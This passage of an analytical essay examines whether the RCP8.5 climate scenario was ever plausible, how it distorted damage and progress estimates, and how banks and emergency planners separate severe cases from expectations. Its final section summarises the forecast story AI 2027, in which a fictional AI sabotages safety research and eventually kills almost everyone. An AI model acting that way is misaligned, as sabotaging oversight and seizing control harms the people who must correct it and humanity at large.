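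Field and McNutt make a stronger case when they reject the charge of a failure of scientific integrity. Pielke and Ritchie had compared the use of RCP8.5 with almost 900 breast cancer studies that relied on what turned out to be skin cancer cells, nearly 250 of them published after the mix-up was known. Schmidt and Jacobs called the comparison absurd. Research on the wrong cells reveals little about breast cancer, whereas a model run under RCP8.5 still shows how the climate responds to that level of forcing, even if the world never reaches it. The comparison is fairer for a study that estimates the cost of doing nothing about climate change, because that estimate depends on what emissions would be without action.

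In *BAU wow wow*, Schmidt (2020) proposed judging a scientific criticism by how much editing it would require, from changing a sentence or two to rewriting every paper from scratch. He thought that if the only result was that people stopped saying "business as usual", that was fine but "not very substantive". He is probably right about studies of ice sheet physics, but a cost estimate that uses RCP8.5 as the baseline would still have the wrong number after the label was changed.

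### The missing middle

The designers of climate scenarios had deliberately left out a central case. The IPCC's 2000 Special Report on Emissions Scenarios called a single best guess "neither desirable nor possible" and emphasised four scenarios so that nobody would take a middle one as the most likely. The designers of the RCPs chose an even number for the same reason.

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist who wanted probabilities attached to the 2000 scenarios, had warned that policy analysts needed to know how seriously to take each scenario and would have to work it out for themselves if nobody told them. Cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies have had to carry out for new regulations since 1981, is one method that pushed them to do so, because it needs a baseline that represents the future without the regulation. An analyst who found one no-policy pathway in the set of four had an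 obvious candidate for that baseline.

The Dutch meteorological institute, KNMI, showed the same caution about the middle scenario in 2023. It had produced projections for RCP4.5 but withheld them while publishing those for the highest scenario. According to Pielke, an official explained that the institute did not want people to "take the intermediate scenario as a prediction". But people who plan sea defences have to assume some scenario, and without the middle one they had to choose from the others.

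A scenario picked for contrast can therefore become the default when nobody offers a central one beside it. Adding a central scenario later may not undo this. CMIP6 included a second no-policy scenario with a forcing of 7.0, which Hausfather placed near the middle of the no-policy range at the time. Researchers still published nearly 1,500 papers with SSP5-8.5 in the next year and a half, and almost five times as many with the old RCP8.5.

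## Was RCP8.5 implausible from the start, or did the world move away from it?

RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, both depend on a huge expansion of coal use. While other researchers were making RCP8.5 their default, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi of the University of British Columbia asked whether the world had that much coal to burn. In 2026 the designers of the new climate scenarios ruled out emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5. Researchers still disagree about whether such emissions were plausible in 2011 and became implausible later, or were implausible from the start.

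### Coal in the ground and coal worth mining

A coal resource is all the coal that geologists have measured or think exists in the Earth's crust. A reserve is the part that companies could mine at a profit with current technology and prices. Reserves are much smaller, because many seams are too thin, deep or broken to mine, and others lie under cities or lakes. Companies also usually recover only about 80% of the coal in a surface mine and 50% in an underground one. *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question* (Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, 2016) reports that when the US Geological Survey updated its old estimates, it found regions where companies could mine less than half of the coal once counted, and only 10% at a profit.

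Energy researchers often divide reserves by annual production to see how many years the reserves would last. For oil and gas, this ratio has stayed at roughly 20 to 50 years for decades, because companies look for more as they use up what they have. For coal, it was more than 300 years in the older assessments. Many modellers expected coal to behave like oil and gas, so that more mining would turn more resources into reserves and the ratio would stay steady.

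Between about 1990 and 2012, geological agencies cut their estimates of the energy in the world's hard coal reserves by two-thirds, and the ratio of reserves to annual production fell from more than 300 years to less than 100. Coal prices and production both doubled after 2000. Reserves fell by about 15%, although higher prices should in theory have made more deposits worth mining. Mining accounted for much of that decline, and Ritchie and Dowlatabadi attribute the rest to better surveys, stricter definitions and the removal of double counting. New machinery, which made mining more productive but suited only the simpler seams, also contributed to a 90% cut in Germany's reserves.

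If coal use grows 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2100, the figure Hausfather gave for RCP8.5 in 2019, the world would burn roughly 260 times its 2010 consumption over that period if growth is exponential, or 340 times if it is linear. That looks just about feasible if reserves would last a little more than 300 years at current production. If they would last less than 100 years, the world would need around three times as much coal as anyone could mine at a profit today.

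### Why the models returned to coal

Most energy models also counted deposits beyond reserves, using a method called learning by extracting, which the energy economist Holger Rogner published in 1997. Companies get better at mining as they mine, so deposits that are too expensive today become affordable later. Rogner assumed that productivity would rise by 1% a year. At that rate, a deposit that costs $40 to extract (per barrel of oil, or the same energy in coal) would cost about $24 after 50 years.

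Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?*, object to how the method applies this gain. Rogner took the highest plausible estimate of each resource and priced it as if companies already had all the future improvements. A model could therefore include coal in 2030 at a cost that miners might not reach for decades. Some models avoid this problem by recalculating costs in every period, but all the models behind the RCPs and SSPs took their supply curves from Rogner's approach. Rogner acknowledged that the improvements he assumed for coal were several times faster than the historical average, and no one had published a test of the assumption. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi compared it with the historical record and found that it explained the running costs of oil and gas production quite well, but not what had happened to coal.

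With a supply curve like this, a model in which oil and gas run short has almost unlimited cheap coal to fill the gap. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi call this the "return to coal". Coal use per person had hardly changed since the 1920s. It averaged 18 gigajoules a year after 1965, the energy in about 600 kilograms of good coal, and rose to 21 during China's boom. Yet coal use per person rises for a long period in all of the original RCP baselines and in 98% of the 200 no-policy scenarios they examined from the IPCC's fifth assessment.

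This weakens an argument that RCP8.5's designers could make, which is that about 40 published scenarios had a similar forcing. If the models behind those scenarios shared an untested assumption about coal, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 40 independent scenarios would be. The 90th percentile of the published scenarios could then lie well outside the range of likely futures.

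Ritchie and Dowlatabadi concluded that RCP8.5 was "exceptionally unlikely" and should not be a priority for research. In an earlier study, Capellán-Pérez and colleagues had given it a 12% chance and found that uncertainty about coal largely determined the result. They had treated estimates of recoverable coal published between 1913 and 2008 as equally likely, although more than 30% of those estimates were higher than the highest modern one. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argued that without the outdated estimates, the chance of RCP8.5 would be virtually zero, and forcing in 2100 could reach at most 6 to 7 watts per square metre.

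Ritchie and Dowlatabadi are right that a survey from 1913 should count for less than one from 2008. "Virtually zero" is harder to defend, because it assumes that nobody finds a much better way to get at deep coal. One possibility is underground gasification, which means burning the coal where it lies and collecting the gas. If it worked everywhere, it could expand reserves by up to 300%. Engineers have tested it for about a century without making it commercial, and they say that a modeller who includes it might as well include nuclear fusion. But a low probability seems safer than none, since fracking turned large amounts of oil and gas into reserves within a few years.

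### The 1% match

In a 2020 commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Glen Peters instead compared RCP8.5 with the International Energy Agency's projections of energy use under policies that governments have adopted or announced. The agency's projections had far lower fossil fuel emissions by 2040 than RCP8.5. Hausfather, Peters and Piers Forster recall on Skeptical Science that the scenario had become less plausible each year as coal use levelled off and clean energy got cheaper.

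The comparison does not depend on how much coal is in the ground, so it adds to the coal argument. But it covers only the two decades to 2040, so it can't rule out a coal boom in the second half of the century, when models project that coal will be turned into liquid fuel on a large scale. It only shows that the boom would have to start from a lower level and be steeper.

Later that year Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that the world's total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5. They also considered it the best match for current and stated policies up to the middle of the century, and considered its emissions in 2100 still "highly plausible". They concluded that "if RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it", according to *"Worst case" CO2 emissions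 scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, a summary from Woodwell Climate Research Center, where Schwalm and Duffy worked.

The argument about time horizons is reasonable. A city planning drains for 2045 needs a scenario that is accurate until then, even if it goes wrong in 2080. But the 1% match is weak evidence that RCP8.5 will be accurate even until 2045.

Suppose two pathways start with the same emissions in 2005, and emissions grow by 1% a year in one and 1.5% in the other. By 2020 their running totals differ by only 4%. By 2100 annual emissions in the faster pathway are 60% higher. A researcher who found in 2020 that the real total was within 1% of the faster pathway's would have learned little about the rest of the century, because the slower pathway's total would have been nearly as close. Errors in the emissions data could easily change which pathway appeared closer.

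A running total is also slow to reflect changes in annual emissions. Schwalm and colleagues wrote that keeping pandemic restrictions in place until the end of 2020 would reduce total emissions since 2005 by less than 1%. They meant this to show that RCP8.5 remained useful, but a total that hardly moves when much of the world economy shuts down will also take years to reflect a gradual slowdown. According to McSweeney and colleagues, emissions roughly tracked RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and then flattened, so in 2020 the early years still kept the total close to RCP8.5 even though annual emissions had fallen below it.

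Hausfather and Peters argued in a reply in the same journal that the match relied on emissions from land use, mainly deforestation, which are much harder to measure than those from fossil fuels. For fossil fuels alone, the International Energy Agency's projections stayed well below RCP8.5 until the middle of the century. The return to coal is an assumption about fossil fuels, so if extra deforestation makes up for missing coal, the totals agree but the scenario is still wrong about the energy system.

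Evidence since 2020 has weakened the case made by Schwalm and colleagues, because emissions over the past decade have been closer to RCP4.5. Fifteen years of data were enough to show that the world was not on the highest pathway, but not to show which of the others it was on. McSweeney and colleagues compare the record with RCP4.5, whose underlying model run included climate policy. Van Vuuren, in Carbon Brief's interview *Prof Detlef van Vuuren* (2026), says that emissions have followed the medium pathway and that the world is "still on this baseline emission scenario". Both descriptions fit the data because the medium pathways separate mostly after 2030.

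### The decision of 2026

Van Vuuren and colleagues published the design of the CMIP7 scenarios in April 2026. They write that emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They cite the 2020 commentary by Hausfather and Peters for this. They mention Ritchie and Dowlatabadi among the critics of the extreme scenarios, but they do not give a shortage of coal as a reason.

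They could hardly have made it one, because in their new High scenario, which they designed to be "as high as plausible", the world also burns considerably more fossil fuel than its estimated reserves. They point out that the total is still less than the estimated resources, and that new technology or higher prices could make the extra fuel recoverable, which is Rogner's argument applied to a smaller amount of fuel.

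To get emissions that high, the designers had to assume that countries roll back climate policy, turn to nationalism and put up trade barriers, and that renewable costs also stop falling, perhaps because the materials for solar panels and batteries become scarce in some regions. They could have used a rich, fossil-fuelled world like the one behind SSP5-8.5, which gave similar emissions, but they chose a divided world because people there would find it harder to adapt, which makes it more useful for studying damage. They also left the effects of climate change on the economy out of every scenario, so that researchers who study those effects later do not count them twice. The High scenario is therefore plausible only if severe warming does not disrupt the economy that produces the emissions.

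The Medium scenario keeps policies as they stood in 2025, so it leaves out pledges that no policy yet supports. At the low end, the designers dropped pathways that required emissions to fall quickly from 2020, because emissions did not fall quickly. The range is now narrower at both ends.

Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probability of their own to define "implausible", though they cite three recent studies that estimate probabilities for future emissions.

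The emission figures in the April paper were placeholders. *CMIP7-ScenarioMIP emissions set and probabilistic climate outcomes* (Kikstra, Högner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the modelling teams produced about 90 candidate scenarios and selected seven. Their data record, *ScenarioMIP-CMIP7 IAM quantification* (2026), lists the model that produced each one. The High scenario came from GCAM, run by a team led from the University of Maryland, and the Medium one came from IMAGE, a model from van Vuuren's institute in the Netherlands.

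There are two sets of totals. Hausfather calculated net emissions, including land use, from the data the teams released on 1 September. In July, *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) reported totals for fossil fuels alone, alongside the April placeholders.

| Scenario | Net CO2 in 2100, per year | Net CO2, 2024 to 2100 | Fossil CO2 to 2100, April placeholder | Fossil CO2 to 2100, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
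| SSP5-8.5 | about 126 | about 7,600 | – | 7,380 |
| High | 55 | 3,820 | 4,349 | 3,438 |
| Medium | 34 | 2,814 | 3,098 | 2,528 |

*All figures are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide.*

By either count, the High scenario emits about half as much over the century as SSP5-8.5. Its emissions in 2100 are roughly a third above today's, whereas emissions in RCP8.5 triple over the century. In the Medium scenario, emissions in 2100 are somewhat below today's.

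The final fossil fuel totals are about a fifth lower than the stylised placeholders in the April paper. That paper said that model results would replace the placeholders, and according to the teams' data record, they had supplied the scenario data in early February, two months before the paper appeared. The lower totals therefore don't suggest that anyone changed their mind between April and July, and Pielke is probably wrong to present them as a second retreat within a few months.

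Schmidt objected on RealClimate to treating the new set of scenarios as any kind of admission, because researchers had planned the update for years. That plan explains why there is a new set, but not why its highest scenario is so much lower. The highest scenarios of the three previous generations all led to similar warming, and Hausfather notes that this is the first time the top of the range has come down.

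### Pielke's case

In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, Pielke compares RCP8.5 with a forecast of his son's height. The boy grew from five feet to six between the ages of 12 and 16, so extrapolating naively would put him at nine feet by 28. Pielke made sure he ate and slept well, and the boy stopped growing at six feet two. Good food and sleep didn't prevent him from reaching nine feet, because he was never going to grow that tall.

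In Pielke's view, a scenario's plausibility depends on the theory and evidence available when its makers build it, not on what happens afterwards. He argues that RCP8.5 was implausible by this standard from the start because it required about five times the world's proven coal reserves, a large industry to turn coal into liquid fuel, and a slowdown in solar power's progress so that coal could keep its market. The cost of solar panels had by then been falling for about fifty years, and he says its later fall continued that trend.

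He is responding to scientists who give climate action much of the credit. Chris Smith, one of the designers of the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future" by curbing emissions. Andrew King, another designer, made the same claim in an article for The Conversation. The full title of King (2026), *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, ends with "because action is making a difference".

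The coal evidence supports Pielke on the important point that lower reserve estimates were already available when researchers chose RCP8.5 in 2007 and when they published it in 2011, but modellers were still using a supply curve from 1997. The agencies cut their estimates of coal reserves by two-thirds between about 1990 and 2012 but by only about 15% after 2000, so most of the cut seems to have come in the 1990s.

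But he goes further than his main source. He writes that the model behind RCP8.5 had no geological constraint on coal, whereas Ritchie and Dowlatabadi describe a supply curve that was far too generous. He also says that every RCP and SSP scenario depends on a return to coal, but they exempt the SSP1 baseline. And they think the change was partly in what people knew. Their earlier paper, published as *The 1000 GtC coal question* (2017), asks whether a vast expansion of coal is "still plausible" and begins by saying that coal's prospects had seemed strong decades ago. The comparison to a nine-foot son therefore doesn't fit, because that would never have seemed plausible.

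### What the two accounts have in common

Hausfather, Peters and Forster, writing on Skeptical Science, defend a position between Pielke's and Smith's. They agree that RCP8.5 was never a likely outcome, even without climate policy, and say a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible. But they think a doubling was possible, and that cheaper clean energy and climate policy have since made that unlikely too.

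One way to estimate how much of the change is real progress is to replace RCP8.5 with the average of the no-policy scenarios in the IPCC's sixth assessment. Measured from that baseline, progress accounts for about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C difference in warming between RCP8.5 and the Medium scenario. The remaining 1°C was unlikely from the start, so avoiding it doesn't count as progress.

The estimate depends on how accurate that average is. Hausfather, Peters and Forster point out that some of the scenarios already include cost reductions since 2011, which would make progress look too small. But if nearly all the no-policy scenarios overstated the return to coal, their average is too high and progress looks too large. Two other organisations' estimates from before the 2015 Paris Agreement were close to the average, which gives it some support, but they may have relied on similar energy models.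 Pielke and three co-authors found in 2021 that emissions had fallen short of the IPCC's no-policy scenarios partly because incomes grew more slowly than the modellers had assumed, which fits neither explanation very well.

Both sides are partly right about solar power. Pielke is right that its cost had been falling long before 2011. But Hausfather, Peters and Forster reply that governments helped to cause the fall, through American research programmes in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s, and then enormous Chinese investment. RCP8.5 describes a world without climate policy, and it is hard to know how much of that support would have survived there. Still, much of the support came before 2011, so the makers of RCP8.5 could already see its results when they assumed that renewables would improve slowly.

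Van Vuuren adds an explanation that doesn't depend on errors about coal or on successful policy. In his Carbon Brief interview, he describes the 2010 scenarios as a funnel that widens over time, and the world has since spent about 15 years near the middle. Even if emissions now began to rise as fast as in RCP8.5, they would start from a lower level and stay below the old path, so forcing would probably not reach 8.5 by 2100. He expects the new High scenario to reach a similar level by 2150. He compares considering RCP8.5 to allowing for traffic jams on a drive to Paris, which was not a mistake even if the driver arrives on time.

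The funnel explains how a scenario can become implausible even if it was reasonable at first. It can't show that RCP8.5 belonged inside the funnel in 2010. To support that claim, van Vuuren cites China's rapid growth in coal use at the time and other high-emission scenarios, but those scenarios shared the assumption in question.

The two accounts are therefore largely compatible. Suppose RCP8.5 relied on an extreme coal assumption and had a 5% chance in 2011, but has a 0.1% chance now. In that case it was never likely, and later events still made it much less plausible. Pielke could accept all of this except the 5%. He thinks the chance was negligible from the start, while Smith and van Vuuren think it was small but worth considering.

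The two published estimates of RCP8.5's probability, 12% and virtually zero, differ mainly in how much weight they give to old coal surveys. The lower estimate is better supported, because coal reserves had already shrunk and the theory that they would be replenished had not been tested on coal. If the lower estimate is right, cheap solar power and climate policy moved the world below the middle of the no-policy range but did very little to avert RCP8.5, because it was already very unlikely. Even 12% is too low for a scenario that so many studies treated as the expected future.

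## What did the wrong baseline distort, and what is a severe scenario good for?

Researchers who treat RCP8.5 as the expected future overstate the damage climate change will do without further action. They also overstate what governments and clean energy have already achieved, because progress looks larger when measured against a worse baseline.

### Progress from two starting points

On Skeptical Science, Hausfather, Peters and Forster put real progress at 0.7°C rather than 1.7°C by changing only the starting point:

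| Starting point | Warming in 2100 without climate policy | Warming in 2100 under current policies | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | about 4.5°C | about 2.8°C | 1.7°C |
| Average no-policy scenario | about 3.5°C | about 2.8°C | 0.7°C |

The baseline also affects how much of the work seems finished. If the world had been heading for RCP8.5, limiting warming to 2°C would mean avoiding 2.5°C of warming, and the 1.7°C already avoided would be two-thirds of that. If it had been heading for the average no-policy scenario, it would need to avoid 1.5°C and would be less than halfway there.

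The error grows when someone converts degrees into money, because each extra degree generally does more damage than the one before. If damage rises with the square of warming, going from 4.5°C to 2.8°C avoids 12.4 units of damage (4.5² − 2.8²), while going from 3.5°C to 2.8°C avoids 4.4. Using RCP8.5 as the baseline therefore makes progress look about 2.4 times as large in degrees, but 2.8 times as large in damage.

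The 0.7°C figure is uncertain. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates governments' climate policies, lowered its estimate of warming under current policies from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026. That 1°C drop is more than 0.7°C but still well short of 1.7°C.

The US National Climate Assessment of 2018 shows how much a damage estimate can depend on the scenario. Its authors estimated the annual cost of climate change to the United States in 2090 under both RCP8.5 and RCP4.5. Three of the largest items were:

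| Type of damage | RCP8.5 | RCP4.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost working hours | $155 billion | $80 billion | 48% |
| Deaths from extreme temperatures | $141 billion | $59 billion | 58% |
| Coastal property | $118 billion | $92 billion | 22% |

The authors presented the difference as damage that the country would avoid by following the lower pathway. But according to Hausfather, emissions in the new Medium scenario are roughly those of RCP4.5's successor. An estimate of what climate change will cost under current policies should therefore start near the RCP4.5 figures, and the benefit of new policy is the amount by which further emissions cuts would reduce them. The full $82 billion a year in avoided deaths overstates that benefit, because it includes some gains that the world has already made and some harm that was never likely.

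Coastal damage changes least because sea level responds slowly to warming. Much of the rise by 2090 will come from warming that happens earlier, when the two pathways are still close together. So the wrong baseline distorts some results much more than others, and we can't correct the whole literature by scaling every number down by the same fraction.

### The political aftermath

Opponents of climate policy used the mistake. McSweeney and colleagues report that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted the Environmental Protection Agency to drop "unrealistic climate scenarios, including those based on RCP8.5" in its 2023 plan for a second Trump term. President Trump's May 2025 executive order on scientific standards, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, describes RCP8.5 as a worst case that assumes more coal use than the recoverable reserves, and adds that scientists have warned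 against presenting it as a likely outcome.

Those statements are broadly accurate, though Pielke complained in *What is a "Worst Case" Climate Scenario?* that the description itself fell short of the gold standard. According to PolicyRisk's *President Orders Science Back to the Gold Standard Era*, federal employees may no longer present worst-case scenarios as likely, a practice many climate scientists had already been asking their colleagues to stop.

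Trump's own statements were much less accurate. His post of 16 May 2026 made false claims about the IPCC, and FactCheck.org's *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* describes other problems with it. The new scenarios were a scheduled update, and they don't support Trump's suggestion that climate change isn't serious, since current policies still lead to about 2.5 to 3°C of warming. When FactCheck.org asked the White House whether Trump had meant to suggest this, a spokeswoman answered that climate activists were still wrong and the president was still right.

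*FACT FOCUS*, an Associated Press fact check, objected to the charge of alarmism. Nine of the ten climate scientists its reporters interviewed said the scenario had been unlikely but plausible when it first came out. This is good evidence of what climate scientists believe but weaker evidence about the scenario itself, because its plausibility depended largely on how much coal could be mined, which climate scientists do not usually study.

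Trump returned to the subject on 23 November, after failed climate talks, this time claiming that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science (Raw Story, *'GONE! GONE! GONE!' Trump posts baffling climate rant saying science was 'withdrawn'*, 2026). In *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'*, Yandell (2026) wrote that this had not happened and that Trump was probably distorting the same update again.

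His administration has also used RCP8.5 to challenge climate policy and official science. In 2025 the Department of Energy published a report to support repealing the endangerment finding, the legal basis for US limits on greenhouse gases. More than 85 scientists objected that the report portrayed scenarios such as RCP8.5 as failed predictions to argue that the risks were exaggerated. The Environmental Protection Agency repealed the finding in February 2026 but said it was no longer relying on the report.

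In August 2026 the US Global Change Research Program, which produces the National Climate Assessment, proposed to amend the fifth edition because of its very high emission scenarios. *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table* (Dessler, 2026) examines all 113 mentions of RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 in that edition, which occur in 98 passages. The edition calls the pathway "very high" in 84 of these passages, "high" in six, and gives it no label in the other eight. It never calls the pathway business as usual. Officials therefore used the scenario as a reason to amend the edition even though the edition had labelled it correctly.

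It is hard to say how much of this the earlier misuse caused. Trump officials were already attacking the 2018 assessment as based on the most extreme scenario, though it used several, and the White House's reply to FactCheck.org suggests that the details of scenarios mattered little to them. They would probably have found something else to attack. But researchers who called RCP8.5 business as usual gave them a criticism that was partly true, which is harder to answer than a false one. Fact checks of a politician can't show whether the public now trusts climate scientists less.

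### A severe climate without severe emissions

The proposed amendment rests on the claims that RCP8.5 is not the expected future and that it is not relevant to policy. In *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2026), Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, agrees that RCP8.5 is not the expected future but argues that it is still relevant to policy, because a scenario can be useful to policymakers even if they don't expect it to happen.

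One reason is that emissions are only one source of uncertainty about warming. Scientists are also unsure how strongly the climate responds to a given amount of greenhouse gas, and how much of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the atmosphere. Hausfather ran each new scenario through a simple climate model 841 times, each time with a different set of values for these unknowns that was consistent with the warming observed so far.

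| Scenario | Central estimate for 2100 | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | 4.9°C | 3.7 to 6.5°C |
| High | 3.3°C | 2.6 to 4.4°C |
| Medium | 2.9°C | 2.2 to 3.9°C |
| Low | 1.8°C | 1.3 to 2.7°C |
| Very low | 1.6°C | 1.1 to 2.5°C |

These figures are from September 2026. In May, Hausfather, Peters and Forster had estimated 2.8°C of warming under the Medium scenario, with a range of 2.1 to 3.7°C. The final version of the scenario emits less fossil carbon dioxide than the placeholder they used in May, so the slightly higher September result must come from other emissions or from changes in the model and its settings.

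The warming ranges overlap a great deal. If the climate is unusually sensitive, the Medium scenario could bring 3.9°C, well above the central estimate for the High one. A government that looked only at emissions could be right about future energy use and still face much more warming than it had planned for.

Dessler goes further and calls the temperatures under SSP5-8.5 a plausible worst case, even if the emissions are implausible. In his runs of the same simple model, 0.5% of those with SSP2-4.5 emissions, or about four out of 841, ended up warmer than the median SSP5-8.5 run. This shows that warming to that median is possible, but hardly that it is a central concern, and half of all SSP5-8.5 runs are hotter than the median.

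The case for studying 4°C of warming is much stronger. Hausfather gives it about a 3% chance by 2100 under the Medium scenario and about 25% by 2150, if emissions continue. Under the High scenario, the chance by 2150 is around 60% for 4°C and roughly 20% for 5°C. These estimates may be too low. Kopp points out that climate models leave out, or only partly include, processes such as thawing permafrost and dying forests, which would release more carbon as the world warms. PBL, the Dutch government's environmental research institute, adds in *New Global Climate Scenarios* that recent temperatures have risen faster than expected, so warming above 4°C is "certainly not out of the question".

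Kopp also cites projections that assign probabilities to future emissions and allow for possible changes in policy. The median forcing in 2100 is 5.1 watts per square metre, with a 90% range of 3.3 to 7.1, and the chance of exceeding 8.5 is 0.5%. So warming of around 4°C is considerably more likely to come from moderate or high emissions combined with a sensitive climate than from the coal boom in RCP8.5.

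Researchers could instead run climate models with moderate emissions and study the hottest results. Dessler agrees that this is possible, but says they have published little work of this kind compared with the work on RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5. That is a good reason to keep using the existing results for now, but a weaker reason to keep running the old scenarios, since researchers could do the missing studies.

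### Results per degree of warming

Researchers can also describe what happens at a given temperature without assuming that the world will reach it. For each model run, they find when the 20-year average temperature passes, say, 3°C above the pre-industrial level, and record the heatwaves or rainfall around that time. They then average these results over many models to describe a world 3°C warmer, whichever scenario led to the warming.

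If people emit less than a study assumed, its description of a 3°C world is still useful, though the world would reach 3°C later or not at all. The timing is a separate calculation. In Hausfather's runs, the world reaches 3°C around 2110 under the Medium scenario and in the 2080s under the High one.

The fifth US assessment did this for 1.5, 2, 3 and 4°C, and again more models reached the hottest levels under very high emissions. Kopp points out that economists also need such runs to estimate how damage rises with temperature. Without them, economists would have to guess how much damage the highest temperatures cause.

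The method works less well for slow processes. Ice sheets take centuries to respond, so the sea will be higher in a world that has been 3°C warmer for fifty years than in one that has just reached 3°C. The method also leaves out how much money people will have when the warming arrives, which affects whether they can afford air conditioning or have to move. Estimating damage in dollars therefore still requires a scenario for the economy.

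### Decisions that depend on the tail

Some decisions depend mainly on unlikely but extreme outcomes. Flood defence is the usual example. Van Vuuren, who lives in the Netherlands, told AP that he "would not like my government to only look at the best-guess scenario".

Suppose a town could raise its sea wall for £10 million, and an extreme flood over the current wall would cost £1 billion. If the chance of such a flood during the wall's life is 2%, the expected loss is £20 million, so the higher wall is worth building even though the town will probably never need it. A council that planned only for the most likely sea level would leave the wall as it is.

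But the chance of the flood matters too. At 0.5% the expected loss is £5 million, and the council would need another reason to build, such as making sure that one flood can't bankrupt the town. At 30% the expected loss is £300 million, and the council should consider much more expensive protection or moving people away. The severe scenario gives the size of the loss, but the council still needs an estimate of how likely it is. Kopp is right that policy relevance is not the same as probability, but how much to spend usually depends on probability too.

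Dropping a severe scenario from planning can therefore be sensible or reckless, depending on what replaces it. *The Quiet Revision, Part Two*, on the Australian website dayboro.au, reports that New Zealand's climate minister ordered local councils in July 2026 to stop using RCP8.5. The councils lose little if they plan for the new High scenario instead and allow for high climate sensitivity, but if they use only the central estimate of the Medium scenario, they will build too low wherever a flood would cost much more than protection against it.

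### How banks and emergency planners keep the two apart

Bank regulators publish an expected case and a severe case side by side. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests large banks every year against two hypothetical economies. In the baseline of its 2025 test, which was close to what private forecasters expected, unemployment stayed a little above 4%. In the "severely adverse" scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 33%, and commercial property prices fell by 30%. The Federal Reserve stated that the severe scenario was not a forecast.

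It used the severe scenario to decide how large a cushion each of the 22 banks needed against losses. The main measure is a bank's capital ratio, roughly the money its shareholders have at stake as a percentage of its loans and other assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Suppose a bank's ratio falls from 13% to 10% in the severe scenario and the bank plans to pay dividends worth another 0.5%. Its cushion is then 3.5 percentage points, which comes on top of a minimum of 4.5%, so it must normally hold at least 8%. (The cushion can't be smaller than 2.5 points, and the largest banks must hold more.)

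The baseline, by contrast, describes expected conditions. Each bank uses it to check whether its planned dividends and share buybacks would leave it with enough capital, and reduces them if they wouldn't. Loan officers don't assume 10% unemployment when deciding whether to approve a mortgage. If they did, they would turn away many people who could repay, and the bank would lose business because of a recession that probably isn't coming.

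The Federal Reserve doesn't need to know how likely its severe scenario is, but it has a rule for how bad the scenario should be. Unemployment normally has to rise by 3 to 5 percentage points, or by more if necessary to reach 10%. US unemployment reached that level in 1982 and 2009, so the scenario resembles recessions the country has had, whereas the coal use in RCP8.5 was far beyond anything in the historical record.

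The British government uses a similar method for emergencies such as floods, power cuts and pandemics. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst case", the worst version they think plausible after leaving out highly unlikely variations. They then estimate its likelihood and impact separately. The 2025 National Risk Register, the public version of this assessment, gives a pandemic a 5 to 25% chance of occurring within five years and places it in the highest impact category.

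Emergency planners use the worst case to decide how much capacity they need, such as how many people they must be able to shelter or treat in hospital. Its likelihood helps them compare risks. Hospitals still set their ordinary staffing by the number of patients they expect.

People can mistake a worst case for a prediction even when it is labeled a "reasonable worst case". In July 2009 British officials published one for swine flu with 65,000 deaths, and newspapers put the number in their headlines. The eventual toll was 457. The figure would have been a terrible forecast, but officials needed to know what the health service might face while they were still unsure how deadly the virus was. They lowered it sharply over the following months as evidence came in, whereas climate researchers kept RCP8.5 in regular use for more than a decade.

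A single worst case can also leave planners unprepared for a different kind of emergency. Before 2020 the British government's pandemic plans concentrated on influenza, and officials thought mainly about how to cope with large numbers of deaths. The public inquiry into Covid-19 criticised this in its first report, in 2024. It recommended that the government stop relying on one reasonable worst case for each risk, assess a wider range of scenarios, and consider how to prevent emergencies as well as deal with their consequences.

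## Where do the fastest AI forecasts lie among all forecasts?

RCP8.5 was at about the 90th percentile of published no-policy scenarios when researchers chose it, and many people who later used it did not know that. The fastest AI forecasts are harder to rank this way because forecasters define the arrival of AI differently and some moved their dates by years during 2026.

### *AI 2027* and its title year

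The best-known fast forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that gets steadily better at programming. By early 2027 the AI can do nearly all of the company's coding, and China steals it. OpenBrain's AI then speeds up AI research, and within about a year of automating coding it becomes superintelligent. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and, with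 some luck, builds AI that does what the committee wants.

*AI 2027* is one of the most widely read AI forecasts. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio recommended it, the US vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to it in an interview, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience, dismissed it as fiction. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, that he and his co-authors chose a story partly because it feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. A story can also lead readers to mistake one vivid possibility for a prediction. The co-authors wrote a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look too confident.

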